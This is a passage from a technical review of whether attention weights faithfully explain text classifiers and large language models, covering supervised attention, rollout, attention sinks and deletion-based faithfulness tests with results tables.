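| Yelp | 95.60 | 95.40 | 96.00 | 92.85 |
| Amazon | 93.73 | 92.90 | 93.04 | 87.88 |
| Anaemia | 88.54 | 90.09 | 90.17 | 88.27 |
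| Diabetes | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 | 85.39 |

The diversity LSTM gained on Anaemia and lost less than two points on every other dataset. On SST it did no better than the encoder without context, so the penalty cancelled the benefit of a recurrent network there. The orthogonal LSTM lost over five points on Diabetes.

The heatmaps became more plausible. On Yelp, the ordinary LSTM gave 28.6% of its attention to punctuation, which makes up only 11% of the text. The modified models mostly ignored it. People preferred the diversity LSTM's explanations to the ordinary LSTM's for 72% of the Yelp reviews. Mohankumar and colleagues also report that attention agreed better with gradients, which is some evidence of greater faithfulness. However, the words' vectors can be distinct and still contain information about other words, so a heatmap from these models can still omit words that affected the prediction.

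Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the encoder alone and added a score for each word in the vocabulary. The score, s, is the same wherever the word appears, so it cannot contain information about the surrounding text. The blend becomes:

c = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ hᵢ

In the simplest version, the model learns one number for each vocabulary word, multiplies the word's input vector by it, and adds up the entries of the result to get the score s. Macro F1 stayed within a few hundredths of the original in most tests across five encoders and five datasets. The largest drop was from 0.91 to 0.85, for BERT on SST with another version of the score.

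To test faithfulness, Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted the top-ranked word from the input text and checked whether the predicted label changed. This test is more demanding than Serrano and Smith's, which removed encoder outputs. The table shows how often the label changed, averaged over encoders and datasets, before and after adding the simplest version of the score.

| How the words were ranked | Additive attention | Dot-product attention |
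|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4% → 7.3% | 5.4% → 4.3% |
| Gradient with respect to the weight | 8.2% → 10.2% | 6.9% → 10.9% |
| Weight times gradient | 11.7% → 14.0% | 8.2% → 11.8% |

The ranking improved only when it included the gradient. The raw attention weights became a worse guide, probably because a word's contribution in the blend depends on both αᵢ and sᵢ, while a heatmap of the weights shows only αᵢ. The gradient with respect to αᵢ has sᵢ as a factor, so it includes what the heatmap leaves out. This method therefore makes explanations based on attention and gradients more faithful, with a small loss of accuracy, but does not improve the ordinary heatmap.

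### Using attention to train a hard-selection model

The generator and predictor of a hard-selection model are difficult to train together. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) traces some of this difficulty to "interlocking", in which each part adapts to the other's poor choices.

The generator and predictor can get stuck on a poor selection because neither can improve by changing alone. Suppose the first sentence of a two-sentence review is more informative, but the generator starts by selecting the second. The predictor then learns to classify from second sentences only. If the generator tries the first sentence, the predictor handles it badly, so the loss rises and the generator goes back to the second.

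The paper gives example losses for this situation. A predictor trained on first sentences has a loss of 1 when it reads the first sentence and 20 when it reads the second. One trained on second sentences has a loss of 10 on the first and 2 on the second. If the generator selects the first sentence with probability p, the expected losses are:

predictor trained on first sentences: 20 − 19p

predictor trained on second sentences: 2 + 8p

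With the better predictor for each value of p, the loss is 2 at p = 0, rises to 7.3 at p = 2/3, and falls to 1 at p = 1. Training reduces the loss in small steps, so if it starts near p = 0 it stays there, even though p = 1 is better. The same problem arises with any set of predictors. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is a straight line in p, and the minimum of several straight lines can have a local maximum between p = 0 and p = 1 but never a separate local minimum there.

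Soft attention makes interlocking less likely because the predictor reads and keeps learning from both sentences. Under certain assumptions, the paper proves that the loss then has a single minimum. But because the predictor can use both sentences, the attention weights at that minimum may favor the less informative one, which would make them a poor explanation. The paper adds that sparsemax can also cause interlocking, because the predictor learns little about sentences with zero weight, and so training doesn't push the model to start using them.

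The proposed method, A2R (short for "attention-to-rationale"), therefore uses attention only to guide the training of a hard-selection model:

1. The generator reads the text and computes attention weights.
2. One predictor reads the whole text, weighted by attention.
3. A second predictor reads only the part of the text with the largest weights.
4. The generator and the attention-based predictor train to reduce that predictor's error, plus a penalty when the two predictors disagree about the label.
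5. The hard-selection predictor trains to reduce its own error plus the same penalty, but its errors do not directly adjust the generator.

After training, only the generator and the hard-selection predictor remain. The penalty stops the generator from learning weights that work for a predictor given the full text but leave the hard-selection predictor with too little information.

To test this, the researchers deliberately caused interlocking on beer reviews. In one experiment, they added a comma or a full stop to the start of each review, with the choice matching the label 80% of the time. The standard hard-selection model for aroma then selected the first sentence in 99.9% of reviews. Its rationales had an F1 of only 3.4 against the human labels, but its accuracy was still 83.3%. With A2R, rationale F1 was 53.2 and accuracy was 85.8%. But A2R did not always prevent interlocking. When the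 researchers first trained the palate predictor on first sentences alone for 20 rounds, both models had a rationale F1 of 0.6.

The next table shows the results on beer reviews without such interference. Each cell gives accuracy, then rationale F1.

| Model | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hard selection | 85.7, 72.8 | 84.2, 65.9 | 83.8, 51.0 |
| HardKuma | 86.0, 71.5 | 85.7, 68.1 | 84.4, 46.7 |
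| A2R | 86.3, 72.9 | 84.9, 70.0 | 84.0, 58.0 |

A2R's rationales matched the labels better than those of standard hard selection for aroma and palate, and its accuracy was slightly higher. These were the aspects on which the standard model had shown signs of interlocking. Early in training, it often selected sentences about the beer's overall impression, which correlates with the other ratings. On film reviews, A2R raised rationale F1 from 24.1 to 34.9.

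These gains are in plausibility. In all three models, the predictor is guaranteed to read only the selected text, and the risk that the generator passes on the label through its choice of words is the same. The comparison shows that attention can help hard selection find better words without making it less accurate. It includes no classifier that reads the full text, so it does not show that attention closes the accuracy gap to such a model.

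### Training attention towards words that people marked

A more direct way to make attention plausible is to show the model which words people consider important. The training objective becomes:

loss = classification error + λ × (difference between the attention weights and the human marks)

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) cites two early studies with encouraging results. Bao and colleagues (2018) reduced errors by more than 15% on average using attention derived from human rationales. Strout and colleagues (2019) found that people judged explanations from supervised attention to be better than those from ordinary attention.

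Eilertsen and colleagues applied the idea to BERT, using about 20,000 posts from HateXplain, in which people had marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive. They trained one of BERT's many attention heads, which are parallel sets of weights, to match the marks. The table compares the result with ordinary BERT.

| Measure | Ordinary attention | Supervised attention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.696 |
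| Overlap with human rationales (F1) | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.778 | 0.753 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | −0.013 |

The overlap score, which counts a match when the highlighted and marked words overlap by more than half, quadrupled with no loss of accuracy. But the area under the curve, which covers every possible cut-off, fell slightly, so some of the gain may depend on how many words each method highlights. One faithfulness measure improved, as the highlighted words came closer to being enough for the prediction on their own, but the other worsened, as removing those words hurt the prediction a little less than before. That is possible because the supervised head is a small part of the network, and BERT can still use the other words through its remaining heads.

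*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) similarly found that supervision changed the attention weights far more than it changed other measures of what the model used. It measured agreement with human marks by AUC, the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, which is 50% for a random ranking. On SST, supervision raised the AUC of the attention weights from 35.6% to 78.6%. The AUC for gradient times input went from 50.7% to 50.6%, and for ALTI, another attribution method, it rose from 59.0% to 64.5%.

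### Human marks compared with random words

If supervision improves accuracy, the human marks may not be the reason. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training some models to attend to the marked words and others to attend to the same number of randomly selected words, avoiding the marked ones where possible (*BERT, are you paying attention?*, 2026). They used BERT and DeBERTa, a related transformer, on film reviews, hate speech, and comments for or against a topic. They also applied SHAP, a feature attribution method, to check whether the words the model appeared to rely on changed when its attention did.

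The table shows results for models trained on all the training data, using the same measure of the difference between attention weights and human marks. The AUC columns show how well the weights agree with those marks.

| Model and dataset | Attention trained towards | F1 | Attention AUC | SHAP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST | nothing | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| BERT, SST | human marks | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
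| BERT, SST | random words | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| BERT, IMDB | nothing | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| BERT, IMDB | human marks | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| BERT, IMDB | random words | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| DeBERTa, HateXplain | nothing | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| DeBERTa, HateXplain | human marks | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| DeBERTa, HateXplain | random words | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

Training with human marks made attention much more plausible on SST and HateXplain, but not on the longer IMDB reviews. F1 improved on all three datasets. Training with random words instead of the human marks produced the whole F1 improvement on HateXplain, about two-thirds of it on IMDB and about a third of it on SST. On HateXplain, SHAP's agreement with the human marks also rose almost as much with random words, so training with the human marks cannot have been the main cause of that rise.

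Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that the extra objective works mainly as noise that stops a model from memorising its training data. They tested this by shuffling the labels, so that a model could fit them only by memorising individual examples. The ordinary models began to do so, but models trained with either kind of supervision did not. This weakens the earlier argument that supervised attention improves accuracy by teaching a model to use the right words.

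The largest gains came with small training sets, and some of these are misleading. With 200 training sentences from SST, BERT's F1 was 0.37 without attention supervision, 0.87 with human marks and 0.84 with random words. A classifier that always gave the same label would score close to 0.37, so BERT had barely learned the task without attention supervision.

Human marks helped more than random words when the training data contained a misleading clue. Herrewijnen and colleagues changed the punctuation in some of 500 film reviews so that positive reviews used exclamation marks and negative ones used question marks. When they changed 75% of the reviews, BERT's F1 on ordinary reviews was 0.55 without supervision, 0.57 with random words and 0.83 with human marks. Training the weights towards the marked words therefore changed what the model relied on, a change that the SHAP scores did not show.

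But the model still used the clue. On reviews with the punctuation reversed, its F1 was 0.01 even with human marks. When only 25% of the training reviews contained the clue, human marks raised this score from 0.07 to 0.27, still far below the 0.90 the same model reached on ordinary reviews. So a heatmap that highlights "brilliant" could come from a model that would change its answer because of a question mark.

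## Whether the findings hold for transformers and large language models

Most classifiers in the original dispute had a single attention layer, so each word had one weight. A transformer has several attention heads in every layer, and in each head, every token (a word, part of a word, punctuation mark or special marker) has its own set of weights over all the tokens in the text. A common version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For a text of 122 tokens, it computes 144 × 122 × 122 weights, or more than two million.

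The label usually depends on one vector in the last layer. This is the vector of the start marker in BERT, and of the last prompt token in a large language model that answers "positive" or "negative". Even if we look only at the attention weights from that position, BERT has 144 of them per word.

These weights are also harder to interpret because every layer mixes information between words. In addition, a residual connection adds each token's previous vector to the output of the attention heads, so a word's information can reach the next layer even if its attention weight is zero.

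In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, for example after "the key to the cabinets". At each layer, they compared the classification token's attention weights with the effect of blanking out each word. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second, slightly negative in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last. In the higher layers, the weights were almost uniform.

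### Getting one score per word

The simplest solution is to average the weights over heads, and often over layers too. This assumes that all heads matter equally, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) give reason to doubt in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They asked a small language model, Phi-3.5-mini, for the length of a player's shortest field goal. One head gave large weights to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the answer, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words.

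Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head:

score of word i = Σₕ θₕ × (attention from head h to word i)

AT2 learned the coefficients θₕ by hiding random parts of the input and recording how the probability of the model's output changed, with 32 such tests for each of 2,000 examples. On summarisation and question answering, it then predicted the effect of removing words about as well as methods that run many removal tests on every new text, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average did badly. Attention weights therefore contain useful information about what a language model relies on, but AT2 needed removal tests to learn which heads were informative.

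Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced, tries to trace the mixing back to the original words. Suppose a transformer with two layers and one head reads a marker followed by "not good". In the first layer, "good" gives 0.8 of its weight to "not" and 0.2 to itself, and the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the marker gives 0.8 to "good" and 0.2 to itself. A heatmap of the last layer would highlight "good" and leave "not" blank. Rollout works as follows:

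1. Average the heads in each layer. Here there is only one.
2. Account for the residual connection by halving every weight and adding 0.5 to each token's weight on itself. "Good" now gives 0.4 to "not" and 0.6 to itself, and the marker gives 0.4 to "good" and 0.6 to itself.
3. Multiply the weights along each path from the marker to a word, then add up the paths. "Not" gets 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and "good" gets 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

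A related method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from the marker to each word. Both words get 0.4 in this example because the narrowest pipe on each path has that capacity.

In the verb experiment, the last-layer correlation with scores from blanking out words rose from 0.29 for raw attention to 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But raw attention in the first layer already reached 0.69. Rollout and flow helped little in sentiment classification. For DistilBERT on 100 SST sentences, the last-layer correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

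Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, whatever the size of their vectors, and it ignores the processing in each layer after attention. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the model's vectors change. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that in language models where tokens can attend only to earlier ones, both methods will favour words near the start unless researchers correct for this.

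A third approach takes the size of the vectors into account. A head's output for token i is:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) score each token by the length of αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) instead of by αᵢⱼ alone, where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight on token j and f(xⱼ) is the vector that the head computes from that token, often called its value vector. A token with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2 then scores higher (0.40) than one with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 (0.08).

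Considering vector length as well as attention weight considerably changed which tokens appeared to matter in BERT, which was tested on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT gave large weights to punctuation and to its special markers, but these tokens contributed little because their vectors were usually short. For the marker that separates two passages, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. Common words also tended to have short vectors, although their attention weights were not noticeably smaller.

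Weighting by vector length still ignores the vectors' direction. A long vector may have no bearing on the label, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out. The method also does not undo the mixing of information between tokens in earlier layers.

### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an example of an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the attention despite having little content. The term comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which found that the last token of a 4,096-token text often gave more than half of its attention to the first token in all but the two lowest layers. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters) went to the marker at the start of a typical prompt.

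Sinks are useful because softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when its output isn't needed. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the language model Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start marker, whose value vector is very small, so the head's output barely changes anything. They argue that attending to the start marker also stops deep models from mixing information between tokens too much. In their test, changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt affected the other tokens' vectors much more when the start marker was removed.

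Sinks are noise in a heatmap. If the start marker takes 80% of the attention in a 100-word review, the words receive 0.2% each on average. A reader can easily leave out the marker and rescale the other weights, but *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) found sinks at later positions too, including in classification tasks. A sink in the middle of a review could enter a top-k rationale even if it is irrelevant to the label. Weighting attention by value vectors should help, since sinks tend to have short ones.

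Sinks can also distort deletion tests. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* reports that removing the initial tokens badly damages a model's performance, because the attention they absorbed has to go to other tokens. A sink could therefore look like evidence in a test that deletes words. *DAC* (2025), which shortens prompts, found that dropping the tokens with the most attention harmed a model's answers to questions about stories more than dropping random tokens did. The high-attention tokens may have held important content, but some of the harm could have come from losing sinks.

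### Attention rationales compared with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether attention picks better words than chance in seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For 500 texts from each dataset, they averaged attention over all layers and heads and kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. They then measured how much of the model's original confidence remained:

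retention = (score with the rationale − score with no text) / (score with the full text − score with no text)

In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive", the score is 0.72, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. They repeated the calculation with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the rationale beats, so 50% is what chance would give.

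They removed the other words either by deleting them or by replacing them with words from other texts, excluding words known to indicate a label. Replacement keeps the text at its normal length. Each cell in the table gives attention's win rate with deletion, then with replacement.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6%, 52.4% | 44.0%, 38.3% | 64.0%, 68.2% | 70.8%, 73.2% |
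| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4%, 45.5% | 50.3%, 49.4% | 66.6%, 65.5% | 57.0%, 51.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2%, 52.7% | 71.3%, 91.8% | 86.4%, 42.6% | 56.0%, 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2%, 51.5% | 52.5%, 75.3% | 85.2%, 74.0% | 47.5%, 49.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4%, 59.6% | 94.9%, 96.3% | 77.3%, 77.5% | 62.2%, 59.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5%, 56.1% | 83.8%, 89.8% | 71.1%, 67.5% | 51.7%, 42.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2%, 53.9% | 84.6%, 80.5% | 63.7%, 65.5% | 49.4%, 46.7% |

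Attention usually did better than chance, but often not by much. It did well on e-SNLI and, for most models, on IMDB. On SST-2 and AG News, many win rates were close to 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call a rationale faithful if its win rate is above 60%. This is a generous standard, because almost two in five random selections can still do as well or better.

The method of removal sometimes changed the conclusion. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate of 55% as the threshold for positive evidence, and switching methods moved 5 of the 28 attention results across it. On IMDB, replacement gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very unnatural text. Results that hold under both methods, such as Qwen's on IMDB and e-SNLI, are the most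 convincing.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method did worse than chance. Of these, 4 used attention and 14 used gradients. Gradients often selected words like "a" at the start of a sentence and missed adjectives like "gorgeous". Attention had a higher win rate than gradients in 25 of the 28 comparisons.

The prompt also affected the results. Across five prompts for SST-2, the win rate of GPT-2's attention ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. GPT-2 was also a poor classifier, with only 52% accuracy on SST-2 and 42% on IMDB under the standard prompt, so its rows in the table are weak evidence of how attention works in a competent model.

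Attention did less well in BERT, which Basu and Chakraborty tested on five datasets. On IMDB, attention rationales were significantly better than random ones for 33.2% of the reviews, compared with 57.4% for gradients. On the other four datasets, attention rationales were not significantly better than random ones for any of the texts. Attention's advantage over gradients may therefore not extend to older transformers.

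They also checked whether rationales that agreed with people's choices were more faithful. On e-SNLI, the correlation between attention's win rate and its overlap with human-marked words was 0.016 for GPT-2, 0.033 for DeepSeek and 0.016 for Mistral. The samples of 351 to 462 texts were too small to rule out a weak relationship, but a strong one is unlikely, so the plausibility of a language model's heatmap is poor evidence that it is faithful.

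### Keeping the same amount of text

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found another way such tests can mislead. Some earlier tests keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score, so they keep more text for methods that give higher scores. On IMDB, they kept an average of 80 words for random scores and 17 for attention. Random scores therefore did better than attention on sufficiency, by 0.132 to 0.052 (higher is better in these versions of the tests).

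Huang and Chan corrected this by raising every score to a power chosen so that the average equals a target. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. Raising both to the power of 0.5 gives 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. Huang and Chan repeated the test with targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and combined the results into one number.

They applied this to raw attention from the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On sufficiency, attention beat random scores for both models on all five datasets, which included film reviews, yes-or-no questions and two text-generation tasks. On comprehensiveness, it beat random scores on IMDB but did worse than random on SST-2 for both models. The words with high attention therefore helped the model reach its prediction, but in short sentences it could often reach the same prediction without them.

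With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, attention had the highest average sufficiency of the eight methods tested, 0.619 compared with 0.510 for random scores. It was second on comprehensiveness, behind Huang and Chan's own method, which combines attention with gradients.

They also deleted words in order of importance and recorded how often the label changed, averaged over 20 steps. This test resembles Serrano and Smith's, but it removes words instead of encoder outputs.

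| Ranking | Llama: IMDB | Llama: SST-2 | Llama: BoolQ | Mistral: IMDB | Mistral: SST-2 | Mistral: BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 | 0.189 | 0.290 | 0.234 |
| Gradient times input | 0.193 | 0.306 | 0.296 | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.302 |
| Attention | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.239 | 0.272 | 0.355 | 0.278 |

Attention was better than gradients at finding the words that decided the sentiment of a review, but worse on BoolQ, where the model answers a yes-or-no question about a passage.

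In these tests, the attention weights could change after words were removed. When Huang and Chan held the attention weights fixed at their original values, gradient times input scored slightly higher than attention on average sufficiency for both models. They conclude that some words with high attention have little effect on the output.

### Changing where a model attends

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed the attention weights by adding a fixed amount to the score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark before softmax, in all layers and heads. If attention determines how much these words contribute, the change should affect the model's predictions. They had reason to expect an improvement because inserting commas between clauses had made later words easier to predict.

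The largest change raised average attention to the chosen words by 16% to 24%, but predictions did not improve consistently. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B, an older language model, improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones. Llama 3.2 3B got worse by up to 5 points, though it was tested with only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's behavior but does not control it, and that these words contribute through what their vectors contain.

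The experiment is weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests. It tested next-word prediction, not classification, and measured the rise in attention only between tokens five positions apart, although many of the predictions depended on words further away. It also changed all heads in the same way. If only a few heads matter, a change to those heads alone might have had a clear effect.

### Accuracy with attention-selected words only

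The loss of accuracy remains largely untested for large language models. No study appears to have compared a large language model's accuracy on full texts with its accuracy on only the words its attention selects. FRESH made this comparison with BERT, but it trained a second classifier on the shortened texts, whereas people usually prompt a large language model without training it for the task.

Huang and Chan ran a test that starts from an empty text and adds words in order of importance. When words were added in attention's order, Llama's label differed from its full-text label 8% of the time on IMDB, 18% on SST-2 and 19% on BoolQ, averaged over 20 steps. With a random order, the figures were 17%, 26% and 21%. Attention's order therefore lets Llama reach the same label from less text, especially on long reviews. But the averages include steps at which the model has most of the text, and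 they measure agreement with the original prediction, which may be wrong.

Using attention to select whole passages can improve a model's answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to choose passages for HotpotQA, where each question depends on two passages mixed in with several irrelevant ones. The models answered better with only the selected passages than with all of them. The result may not extend to scattered words selected from a review, because whole passages keep their sentences intact.

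*Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) pruned words from GPT-2 prompts for three classification tasks, including SST-2 and Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars, and found attention weights of limited use for choosing which words to prune. But it pruned only the worked examples that show the model how to do the task, not the text to be classified.

A simple, direct test would be to give a language model the top 10%, 20% and 50% of words by attention and compare its accuracy with that on the full text and on random selections of the same size. Researchers would need to try several prompts, because the choice of prompt affected GPT-2 so much. They would also need to count the computation used to score the words, since the model has to process the full text first.

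### The conclusions of 2019

Jain and Wallace's warning against presenting raw attention weights as reasons applies at least as strongly to transformers, which mix information from different words in every layer. A heatmap also depends on which heads and layers were chosen, and readers rarely see that choice. The near-zero correlations on e-SNLI show that the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations also holds for transformers.

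Serrano and Smith's finding that gradients rank importance better than attention does not hold generally for language models. Attention did better than gradients on sentiment in both 2026 studies, and in most of Basu and Chakraborty's other comparisons. This is partly because the gradient methods did badly, sometimes worse than chance. The comparison with Serrano and Smith's result is not exact, since they used gradients with respect to the attention weights, which neither 2026 study tested.

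None of these studies searched for very different attention weights that leave a language model's classification unchanged, or trained a second language model to imitate the first with different attention weights. They also did not measure attention's precision on reviews with separate ratings, where the trade-off claim began. Extracting attention weights requires access to a model's internals, so the tests cover only open models, most of them small and well behind the best systems of late 2026.
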